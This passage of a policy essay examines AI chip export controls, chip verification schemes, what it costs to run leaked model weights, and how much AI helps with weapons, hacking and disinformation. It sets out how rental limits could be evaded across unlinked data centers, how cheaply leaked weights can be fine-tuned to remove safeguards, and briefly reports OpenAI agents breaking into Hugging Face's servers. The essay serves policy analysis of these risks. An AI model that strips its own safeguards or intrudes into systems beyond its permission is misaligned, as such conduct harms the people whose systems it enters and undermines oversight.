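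The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Department of Justice (2026) said it was commenting on an open case to correct inaccurate reports. It has announced no charges against Megaspeed, which has said its business is lawful.

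The press has published several sums of money, and each measures something different:

- Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.
- ChinaTalk gives reported purchases of at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips.
- NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that a Malaysian subsidiary imported $4.6 billion of hardware between December 2024 and December 2025.

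None of these is an estimate of what reached China. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, the imports alone would amount to about 115,000 chips, enough for three or four training runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many advanced processors were sent on to China over several weeks and sold there for several times their retail price. In 2026, Indonesian police raided another Megaspeed subsidiary and found rows of empty server racks.

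As the empty racks show, a single inspection confirms only where the chips were at the time. Rented data centers have no equivalent of the seals and cameras that the IAEA uses to monitor nuclear material between inspections.

The alleged methods of chip smuggling resemble those of A. Q. Khan's network, with shell companies, middlemen and workable paperwork. After the United States blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023, its partly owned California subsidiary renamed itself Aivres and kept buying from Nvidia, which judged that Aivres met the rules. According to ChinaTalk, The New York Times found that Aivres had sent out more than $5 billion of American technology. Khan's customers still had to get their centrifuges working, which Libya never did, whereas a smuggled AI chip is a finished product that Chinese data center engineers already know how to use.

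Enforcement is harder because Nvidia makes money from the sales and holds the records investigators need. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over his relationship with Megaspeed's founder. The board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump called for it, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness, not a target. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that Huang told lawmakers Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China. ChinaTalk doubts that Commerce will enforce the new rule at all after the White House took Huang's side.

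### What the lag can and cannot prove

The obvious way to judge chip controls is by how far behind the controlled developers are. Open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, according to O'Brien and colleagues, and American evaluators put Z.AI's GLM-5.2 about six months behind. If the controls caused this gap, they have delayed those developers, but by less than the four years the Soviet Union took to copy the bomb.

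The United States might lead China by several months even without the chip controls, because American developers have more capital and easier access to chips at home. The United States is likely to have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2026, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had expected Chinese companies to be leasing nearly 4 gigawatts abroad by 2029.

The controls could also be having more effect than the gap in ability suggests. Chinese companies can narrow that gap by learning from published research and, allegedly, from distillation, however few chips they have. For this reason, ChinaTalk expects the gap in ability to be narrower than the gap in compute, which is what its model is designed to measure. If a follower catches up by copying, the lag depends as much on how freely the leader sells access to its models as on how many chips the follower has.

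Release dates also distort the measure, because a developer can finish a model months before releasing it, or restrict access to it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Counting from public releases therefore understates the lead of any company that withholds its best model. Developers on the other side may withhold models too, so the size of the error is unknown.

Finding the effect of the controls would require comparing China with a China that could buy chips freely. ChinaTalk's model attempts this for the November rule by estimating how much later Chinese companies will reach a given amount of compute than they would have without it. If they reach in June what they would have reached in March, the delay is three months. Each additional tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the delay at the end of 2028, so the six months in the article's title would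 mean stopping roughly half of it. ChinaTalk calls its estimates of China's rented compute illustrative, and uncertainty about how much of it the rule will reach accounts for about half the spread in the results.

### Differences from uranium

Uranium emits radiation that instruments can detect, and particles of it stick to surfaces, so inspectors who wipe a wall can find traces of enrichment that the operator never declared. A chip emits only heat, which is the same whether the chip is training a weapons model or sorting photographs. Inspectors can find a big data center by its size and power lines, but they can't tell from these signs what its chips are computing.

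This is easier for the largest sites. Epoch, a research group, tracks foreign data centers linked to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk finds that three data centers in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the compute at those sites. A regulator could visit all three in a day. But a tracker can list only the sites it has found, so the figure is weak evidence that small or disguised ones are rare. A site at the 750-chip threshold is far too small to spot from outside, so the rule depends on suppliers' and customers' paperwork.

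AI chips also have many ordinary uses. Highly enriched uranium has so few civilian uses that an unexplained shipment is suspicious in itself, but a shipment of AI chips is normal business. Inspectors therefore have to judge what a data center's owners intend to do. The Acheson-Lilienthal board wanted to avoid this problem through international ownership, but no government is going to put every data center under an international owner. A data center can also switch from one kind of work to another in minutes, without moving any equipment.

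The third difference is that the compute needed to train a model to a given standard falls each year as researchers find better algorithms, whereas making a kilogram of 90 per cent uranium will still take 193 SWU in a hundred years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image recognition model had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, or by half about every 16 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to predict text to a given standard halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

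The next table applies these rates to the 750 chips, which today would need 10.6 years for a run of 10^26 operations. It shows how long they would need to train an equally good model three years from now.

| Estimate | Compute needed falls by half every | Improvement per year | Time for 750 chips after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7 times | 2.2 years |
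| Language models, slow end | 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.8 years |
| Language models, central estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times | 6 months |
| Language models, fast end | 5 months | 5.3 times | 26 days |

These are rough extrapolations from past rates, for tasks much simpler than the ones people worry about, and a method that saves compute on a small model may save less on a large one. A developer would also have to know the better algorithms, and companies keep some of them secret. But even the slowest rate would cut ten years to about two.

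Whether falling compute requirements matter depends on why a government controls chips. If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, the lead can survive because both sides benefit. If the aim is to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, such as help with making a pathogen, controls only delay the point at which a small cluster is enough to train a model that has it. The threshold for control has to fall over time to have the same effect, and each cut brings more ordinary companies under the rule. Sastry and colleagues accept that progress in algorithms and hardware limits what compute controls can do. They also warn that chip controls would miss, from the start, specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and periodically reviewing which technologies are controlled.

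### Checking what chips are doing

Chip controls are hard to enforce without a way to check where the chips are and what they are computing. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures resemble the declarations that IAEA safeguards start from.

Sastry and colleagues discuss several further measures, though they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable. One is an international registry of AI chips. Cloud providers and developers could also report how much compute they use for training, and some monitoring systems might reveal the type of work a chip is doing without exposing the customer's data. Stronger proposals would build controls into the hardware. Chipmakers could limit how fast chips exchange data, so that nobody could join thousands of them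 for one large training run, or design them to require several parties' permission before such a run could start. Some of these ideas are already in pilot projects, but others still need basic research.

A chip's location would be the easiest thing to check, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server's message within one millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 300 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. Real networks are slower, which makes the possible area larger, but the method could probably distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in northern China. It would help against smuggling but not against the misuse of rented chips, which stay at their declared location while their users log in from another country.

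Shavit (2023) tackles the harder problem in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a model that Google DeepMind trained. The scheme has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, or a short code calculated from them, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, detailed enough to prove to the inspector that the run in the record produced the weights in the snapshot.
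3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can gather a large number outside the system.

An inspector would examine a sample of chips and ask the developer to account for every snapshot. A snapshot that matches no declared run would be equivalent to material unaccounted for. A large run uses many chips for weeks, so even a small sample is likely to include one of them, but a run on a few chips could easily escape detection.

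Nobody has used such a system to police an agreement between rival states, and a determined state would attack its weakest points. The chips would have to withstand an operator who owns them and has years to open them, alter their software or extract their secret keys, whereas an IAEA seal only has to reveal tampering. A developer might also falsify records by inventing a harmless run that appears to explain the snapshot, and it is unclear how much that would cost. Companies and governments would both insist that inspectors check records without learning commercial secrets.

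The third part may be the hardest to achieve. Millions of chips without any such feature are already in data centers, and the smuggling estimates show that governments do not know where all the exported ones are. Governments would have to wait for the old chips to wear out or become too slow to matter, and meanwhile better algorithms would make each chip more useful for training.

Verification of this kind would cover a developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps it unreleased, unlike today's export rules, which let an American company buy as many chips as it likes. Inspectors could confirm that the training run took place, how large it was, and perhaps what data the developer used. They could not confirm that they had been shown every copy of the weights.

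## Does control of chips still matter after weights have leaked?

A developer needs tens of thousands of chips for months to train a leading model, so governments have something to control. After a leak, the training is already done, and whoever has the weights needs only enough chips to run the model. That number depends on how many copies they want to run.

### What one copy needs

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, has a trillion weights. It uses only 8 of the 385 experts in a layer for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so the whole model has to sit in the chips' fast memory. The minimum number of chips therefore depends on memory more than on speed. Like the file size, the memory needed depends on how much space each weight takes:

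1 trillion weights × 2 bytes (16 bits) = 2 TB

1 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes (4 bits) = 0.5 TB

The published sizes are close to this. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, gives about 2 TB for the 16-bit version and 594 GB for the 4-bit one. Storing a weight in fewer bits means rounding it, which can make the model worse. Moonshot rounded the weights during training so that the training could correct for some of the errors. Others have since shrunk the model to about 340 GB by storing most weights in two bits, which probably made it somewhat worse.

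| Bits per weight | Size of Kimi K2.6 | H200 chips needed just to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 15 |
| 4 | 594 GB | 5 |
| Mostly 2 | 340 GB | 3 |

An H200 has 141 GB of memory. In practice a copy needs more chips than the table shows, because the chips must also store the text each user is working on. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a recipe from the makers of a free program for running large models, lists either eight H200s or about 640 GB of memory in total. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.6 Deployment Guide* also uses one server with eight H200s. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, calls eight of the older H100s the minimum practical set-up, and SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* ran the model on four B200s.

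The much larger Kimi K3 needs two to four times as many chips. NVIDIA asks for 32 H200s. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model needs at least 16 B200s and barely fits on eight B300s.

| Chip | Chips for one copy of Kimi K2.6 | Chips for one copy of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 | 32 |
| H200 | 8 | 32 |
| B200 | 4 | 16 |
| B300 | 4 | 8 |

IntuitionLabs, a firm that compiles chip prices, cites estimates of $250,000 to $320,000 for an eight-chip server with H100s and $320,000 to $420,000 for one with H200s. Export controls raise the price in China. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, puts an eight-chip B300 server at about $550,000 in the United States and nearly twice that in China, where Nvidia may not sell it.

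Renting chips is much cheaper than buying them for anyone who needs the model only briefly. An H100 rents for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, and the median advertised price is $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Amazon charges $55.04 an hour for eight H100s without a commitment, according to IntuitionLabs. A private copy of a trillion-weight model on eight rented H100s therefore costs between $22 and $55 an hour. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 of its own H100s at $64 an hour, a "spot" price for spare capacity, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after launch.

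H200 rental prices rose 160 per cent between January and October 2026, according to data cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The increase is an obstacle for someone who wants thousands of chips but hardly matters to someone who wants eight for an afternoon.

There are slower and cheaper ways to run a copy. Moonshot's guide describes a server that keeps much of the model in ordinary memory and uses eight L20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It generated 24.5 tokens a second in a test with 48 requests at once. According to the guide, two gaming cards in a server with about 2 TB of ordinary memory can also fine-tune Kimi K2.6 at 44.55 tokens a second. In the experiment described earlier, 400 conversations were enough to remove a small model's new protections. If each conversation is 1,000 tokens long, one pass through them would take about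 two and a half hours on those two cards. A larger model may need more examples, but one pass through ten times as many would take about a day.

### How many copies 750 chips can run

The American rule of November 2026 limits rented chips to about 750 H100s or H200s, far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time. That many H200s can run 93 copies of Kimi K2.6, at eight chips per copy.

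Each copy can serve many users at once because the chips process their requests together. SemiAnalysis measured this with requests of about 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000 tokens. With 32 requests at a time, one server generated 29 tokens a second for each, or about 22 words, which is faster than anyone reads. With 64 requests, it generated 17 tokens a second for each. So 93 copies can handle about 3,000 requests at once at the higher speed, or nearly 6,000 at the lower one. At the lower speed, they would generate about 8 billion tokens a day, or roughly 6 billion words.

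Newer chips perform better under the same limit. A B200 has 2.3 times the processing power of an H200, so the limit allows about 333 of them. Each copy of the model needs four, so that is enough for 83 copies. SemiAnalysis found that four B200s could serve 64 requests at 32 tokens a second each, so the 333 chips could handle about 5,300 requests at almost twice the H200s' speed for that load.

A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 H100s, 4,000 times as many as the eight needed to run one copy of the finished model. A chip limit meant to stop training would therefore still let people run many copies. To prevent that too, a government would have to restrict rentals of eight chips, which would also affect universities, hospitals and small software companies.

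The limit is also easier to evade for inference than for training, because the rule counts linked data centers together and separate copies of a model don't need to be linked. A company could run 90 copies in each of ten unrelated data centers and give each a different share of the work. Katten describes linked sites as ones that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole, and ten separately rented sites wouldn't have to do any of that.

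### Harms that need one copy and harms that need many

Someone who wants advice on making a poison or a pathogen needs one copy of the model for a few hours. The server would be idle most of the time because one person cannot read fast enough to keep it busy. A limit on compute has no effect on this use unless it stops people from getting any suitable hardware.

Other harms depend on doing many things at once, such as holding thousands of conversations with fraud victims, flooding a public debate, or running many agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves using software tools. Moonshot built Kimi K2.6 to split a job among as many as 300 agents working in parallel over 4,000 steps, up from 100 agents and 1,500 steps in the version it released in January.

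The table applies SemiAnalysis's measurements to four kinds of use. It assumes 32 requests per copy on H200s and 64 on B200s. The rents are GMI Cloud's August 2026 prices, $2.60 an hour for an H200 and $4.00 for a B200, which may now be too low.

| Use | Requests at once | H200s | Rent per day | B200s | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person asking for advice | 1 | 8 | $500 | 4 | $400 |
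| One team of agents of the size Kimi K2.6 supports | 300 | 80 | $5,000 | 20 | $1,900 |
| Conversations with fraud victims | 5,000 | 1,256 | $78,000 | 316 | $30,000 |
| A workforce of agents | 100,000 | 25,000 | $1.6 million | 6,252 | $600,000 |

The last row is out of reach for almost everyone except large companies and states. A successful criminal gang could manage the second row, and perhaps the third if the fraud pays well.

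Agents can take more compute than the table suggests, because an agent sends the model its work so far at every step. If an agent takes 500 steps and its history averages 200,000 tokens, the model handles 100 million tokens, about as many as in 11,000 of the requests SemiAnalysis tested. Most of the history stays the same between steps, so software such as vLLM stores the results of processing it and reuses them. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* estimates that coding agents cost $0.12 per million tokens at the rates big cloud companies pay for chips, so the 500-step run would cost about $12. An attacker whose rented server is idle half the time would pay more.

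The best-documented hacking campaign suggests that a serious operation also needs little compute. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, and that Claude made thousands of requests at the peak, often several a second. A server with eight H200 chips handles about one request a second of the size SemiAnalysis tested, so five a second would take five servers, or 40 chips, at about $2,500 a day. The group's requests were probably longer and could have needed several times as many chips, but that would still be far below 750.

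Compute limits how fast someone can do harm more than how much they can do in total. Work that takes 80 chips one day takes eight chips ten days. The delay matters little to a fraudster who is in no hurry, but it matters more in hacking, because defenders repair flaws as they find them and a slow attacker has fewer left to use. It also matters in anything that resembles a race, such as using agents to speed up a state's weapons research.

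### What a cloud provider can check

Most people who want eight or more suitable chips will rent them, so rental companies can check who their customers are. The November rule already makes suppliers ask who owns a foreign data center's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data center's checks. The rule also covers access through a middleman.

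These checks serve a trade policy, though, and would do little about a leaked model. They screen customers by where their company has its headquarters, so a criminal in an unrestricted country passes. They also apply only to large amounts of compute, and eight H200s come to about 1 per cent of the rule's limit. According to Katten, American companies exempt from the licence requirement for high-risk countries must report every month. Such reports help governments locate chips but don't reveal what a customer runs on them.

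A cloud provider usually doesn't know whether a customer is running a leaked model. It can see who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It could compare the files on its machines with a list of leaked models, but a customer can keep a file encrypted until it reaches the chips' memory, and fine-tuning changes the file enough to defeat a simple comparison. Inspecting the chips' memory would catch more, but hospitals and banks use the same services and would object.

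Rules on large rentals are more likely to work. A government could require providers to verify the identity of anyone who rents more than, say, 100 chips and to report the rental. Very few honest customers need that many, and those who do can usually prove who they are. These rules would cover the fraud and workforce rows of the table. A customer could still split the rental among several providers, so one office would have to collect the reports and add up the rentals.

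The largest clusters of chips are in few places, which makes such a rule practical. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15 per cent, and that 30 countries have public cloud regions with suitable chips. But many providers offer small rentals. EconoTimes based its figure for one week's advertised H100 prices on 36 listings from 34 providers, and an attacker who needs eight chips can choose the least careful of them.

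Gomes thinks restrictions on access can backfire by moving people from auditable services to smuggled chips, foreign providers and home computers. This is a good argument against strict checks on small users, who can easily move to their own hardware. It is weaker for large users, since a home has no room for 1,000 chips or the power to run them. Gomes would instead build checks into the chips to limit how much work they do for any program whose identity cannot be verified. This cap could stop thousands of copies of a leaked model from running, but a single copy might stay below it. It also would not affect chips already in use.

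### Smaller models, cheaper chips and states with their own

The most serious objection to relying on compute is that the thief can distill the large model into a smaller one and use that instead, with no provider watching for suspicious accounts. One eight-H200 server can generate a billion tokens of the large model's answers in about 11 days, which costs about $5,500 at GMI Cloud's August price. Training the small model would also take chips, but far fewer than the original took. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama already run small models on ordinary computers. If the thief publishes the small model, others can use it without paying for the distillation.

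The small distilled model will be worse, and probably much worse at long tasks such as breaking into a well-defended network. It may lose less of its ability to give advice, since the user then mostly needs facts and explanations. So distillation weakens the compute barrier most for harms that need only one copy of the model, where the barrier was already weak.

Hardware is also getting cheaper, but much more slowly than the use of AI models. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT) fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Hardware costs fell only about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, a $370,000 server would still cost about $62,000 after five years and $10,000 after ten. Most of the 280-fold fall must therefore have come from other sources, mainly smaller models that became as good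 as the old large one. Within a few years, a home computer may well run a new small model with the same abilities as today's trillion-weight models, though it is unlikely to run those models themselves at full quality.

Chip limits are weakest against a state that makes its own chips. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their chips the day it came out last spring. Small chip clusters handicap China in training, but running a copy of a model takes only a few servers. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at 1.2 million H100s, and these would be enough to run another 150,000 copies of Kimi K2.6. If the Chinese state stole a leading American model, it could immediately use the model on a very large scale.

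A poorer hostile state would have to buy its chips through middlemen. Ninety-three eight-chip servers cost $30 million to $39 million at American prices and perhaps twice that on the black market. One smuggling network that American prosecutors broke up moved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to Gomes. That is enough for about 430 servers, each able to run its own copy of the model.

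### How much protection is left

An individual who wants advice from a leaked model faces almost no barrier. Renting chips for a few hours costs less than a good laptop, and someone else may already have set up an altered copy. The public's main protection from this person is their lack of skill. Running thousands of agents, however, costs more than an individual can afford.

Control of chips gives partial protection against a criminal group that has obtained leaked weights. Such a group can afford dozens of chips, enough for a serious hacking operation, but it would struggle to rent thousands without attracting attention. Identity checks and reports of large rentals are most useful against criminal groups, because these groups have money but need to hide who they are. These measures would keep their operations smaller and slower and make arrests more likely.

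Chip controls are no meaningful obstacle to a large state that has the weights and its own chip industry or data centers. A smaller state under sanctions would have fewer AI agents than it wanted and would pay more for each, but it could still run enough to do a lot of damage.

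## Where do material obstacles remain for someone who has the weights?

Someone who runs a leaked model gets text, computer code and instructions to other software. The harm they can do with these depends on what else they need. Attackers break into a computer network by sending it commands, which a model can write and send. But a nuclear bomb requires fissile material, and a model can only give advice about how to get it.

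### Nuclear weapons

Bajema and Zarka (2025) asked specialists how AI might affect each stage of making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research organisation, published their year-long study, *Revolution or Evolution?*, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded it. The researchers interviewed experts, ran a survey of about 150 questions and discussed the results at a workshop. Respondents answered only in their own field, so each nuclear question received 20 to 42 answers.

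The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser" that mostly helps people who already have expertise and resources. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium and does not significantly reduce the cost or risk of a nuclear weapons programme. Most respondents thought it could help with design simulations if the user had good data, but many doubted it would be useful for the most specialised parts, such as a weapon's plutonium core.

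The survey is weak evidence for any more detailed conclusion. Bajema and Zarka publish no percentages, and "most" of 20 people can mean 11. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and they were judging the models of 2025.

A second group of experts reached the same view about fissile material. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, and the VCDNP brought together AI and nuclear security specialists in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes two virtual meetings, in July and October, plus consultations. The Forum also mentions in-person workshops, and neither account gives the number of participants. The organisers concentrated on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear plants. They left out weapon design, partly because outsiders can make little progress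 on it without classified information.

According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, a malicious actor's main bottleneck is access to nuclear material, more than dangerous knowledge. The participants worried most that a model could help plan a theft. Nuclear operators publish more about their plants in licence applications and environmental reviews than most attackers could digest. A model could search these documents for weak points and help an attacker choose a target. But Case Lackner and Kara note that the attacker would probably still have to get past guards and barriers to enter the most dangerous sites. Some participants added that older software could already sift large amounts of data.

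The Forum suggests that strengthening nuclear sites may be a better focus than the abilities of AI models. That suits its members, who would otherwise have to restrict their products. The Forum also paid for the workshops, and the VCDNP was involved in both studies, so the studies' agreement is less independent than it looks. Still, the conclusion about material matches the historical record, including the case of Libya, which had bomb drawings but did nothing with them.

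Unlike a thief, a government that wants to make its own material has to learn how to produce it. Much of that is plant engineering, which the Smyth Report left out, and a capable model could teach some of it. Respondents in the VCDNP survey thought AI might help to optimise and troubleshoot enrichment, though lack of data would limit it. If Kemp is right that most countries could already build basic centrifuges, a model would save such a country time, but the state would still have to build and run the machines. The 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in a first bomb take about 4,800 SWU to produce, at 193 SWU per kilogram.

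### Biological and chemical weapons

Biological weapons have no single ingredient as scarce as fissile material. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says her team's tests found several open-weight models roughly comparable to the leading closed ones, but she calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker still has to obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it.

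The best evidence on how much a model helps with the laboratory work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It involved 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were assigned to use the internet and the leading chatbots, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a chatbot.

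Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect, though. The researchers had expected about 40 per cent of the chatbot group and 19 per cent of the others to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.74 to 2.62. So the chatbots may have made people somewhat less successful, or more than twice as successful.

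Other results suggest that chatbots gave a modest benefit. In the chatbot group, 69 per cent of participants kept human cells alive, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and chatbot users did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show the hand movements involved.

The trial is more reassuring about the chatbots of mid-2025 than about the skill barrier, since five people completed the core tasks without any AI after at most 156 hours in the laboratory. But Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask them to combine the steps into one continuous process. Someone working in secret would first have to buy the equipment and materials and set up the laboratory, and the trial did not test how much a model helps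 with that.

Bajema and Zarka found a similar pattern for chemical weapons, based on 17 to 34 answers per question. AI could help someone search the literature or find suppliers, but they would still need large quantities of starting chemicals, industrial equipment and the skill to handle poisons safely. Existing methods for making the traditional agents already work, so a proliferator has little reason to look for new ones.

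### Screening orders for DNA

The supply of made-to-order DNA is the closest thing biology has to a chokepoint. The genetic sequences of many pathogens are public, much as the principles of the atomic bomb were, and AI can now propose new sequences. But someone still has to make the DNA, and laboratories commonly order it from specialised companies. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how a company can screen an order. The company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order.

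Many of the major companies do this voluntarily, but others do not, and about 34 per cent of the world's providers are in China. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, want more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

Even if 80 per cent of providers ran the checks, a buyer who knew which ones didn't could go straight to one of them, whereas a buyer who had to guess would be checked four times out of five. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and public disclosures to leave it unclear which providers might let a dangerous order through.

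The screening software also has to keep up with AI. In October 2025, researchers showed in computer tests that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past it. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies had already sent out fixes, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

The law caught up only partly in 2026. In the United States, a 2024 framework had made screening a condition of federal research money, but an executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace it (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement took eighteen months. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what the White House issued on 5 November 2026:

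- Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the government's standards agency has verified. They must also check their customers and report suspicious orders.
- Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
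- Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Attackers are unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy leaves out the buyers most likely to be dangerous. Two bills in Congress would widen the rules. One, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, went to the Senate's commerce committee in January. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who called for mandatory screening in an open letter in June, which would put the burden mainly on DNA companies rather than their own.

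Other governments are still preparing rules. Britain published guidance in 2024 and was considering legislation in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins also thinks American rules could spread by themselves, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

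DNA is a much weaker chokepoint than fissile material, even where screening works. Many suppliers sell it, nearly all orders are harmless, and dangerous organisms also exist in nature and in laboratory collections. A laboratory that has some DNA can also copy it cheaply, as it could with weights, so screening has to stop the first delivery.

### Hacking and persuasion

Hacking has no step at which a supplier could refuse to ship something. A flaw in a program is a mistake in its code, and the attack that exploits it is also code. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, they needed no material beyond the chips they ran on and a network connection. An attacker with stolen weights would need the same things.

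The target's defenses are also software measures, such as repaired flaws, passwords and alarms, and defenders can use AI to improve them. The attacker faces physical obstacles only when trying to damage machinery. Nuclear plants, for example, keep critical control systems disconnected from outside networks, which is one reason Case Lackner and Kara expect an attacker to need physical access. These systems are much harder to reach than a hospital's patient records.

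Persuasion requires even less material, because the message itself causes the harm. Bajema and Zarka report an "overwhelming consensus" among their biological experts that generative AI could produce disinformation that hampers a public health response and increases casualties. Each question in the biological part of the survey drew 29 to 53 answers. Across all three types of weapon, respondents considered disinformation and help with planning the most immediate risks. Bajema and Zarka also say that a false report of a chemical attack could have a greater effect than a real one.

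These are judgements about what AI could do, and the survey did not measure whether anybody believed a false message or acted on it. A message also has to reach people. Social networks, phone companies and banks can close propagandists' and fraudsters' accounts, which is a real obstacle, but they have to detect these users after they have signed up. Someone running a private copy of a model can keep generating new messages while looking for a service that is slower to react.

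### Ranking the harms

The table orders the harms by how much the holder of the weights still has to obtain in the physical world.

| Harm | What the model can supply | What the holder still needs | Physical obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Help with design, engineering or planning a theft | Fissile material | Very high |
| Chemical weapon | Help with methods and suppliers | Starting chemicals, equipment, safe handling | High |
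| Biological weapon | Help with methods and design | Organisms or DNA, a laboratory, practised hands | High, but less certain |
| Sabotage of machinery | Attack code and plans | A connection to the machine, or access to the site | Varies with the target |
| Theft or disruption of data | Most of the attack | Chips and a network connection | Almost none |
| Disinformation and fraud | The messages | Chips, accounts and an audience | Almost none |

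Few states or groups could turn a leaked model into a nuclear bomb, for the reason given in the first row. The chance q that whoever obtains the secret can use it stays close to zero for a terrorist group that wants a bomb, with or without the weights. For hacking, q is close to one for anyone with some skill and money for chips. A leak therefore adds most to the harms at the bottom of the table, where no safeguard like the control of fissile material backs up the secrecy.

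The table does not rank the harms by size, and a harm with a small q can have a very large H. Suppose the holder of a leaked model has a 90 per cent chance of using it to do one unit of damage by hacking and a 1 per cent chance of using it to do a thousand units with a pathogen. The expected damage is 0.9 units from hacking and 10 units from the pathogen, about eleven times as much. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer could reasonably worry most about biology even though hacking has fewer obstacles. For the same reason, a small weakening of the biological obstacles matters a lot.

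### Will the physical obstacles last?

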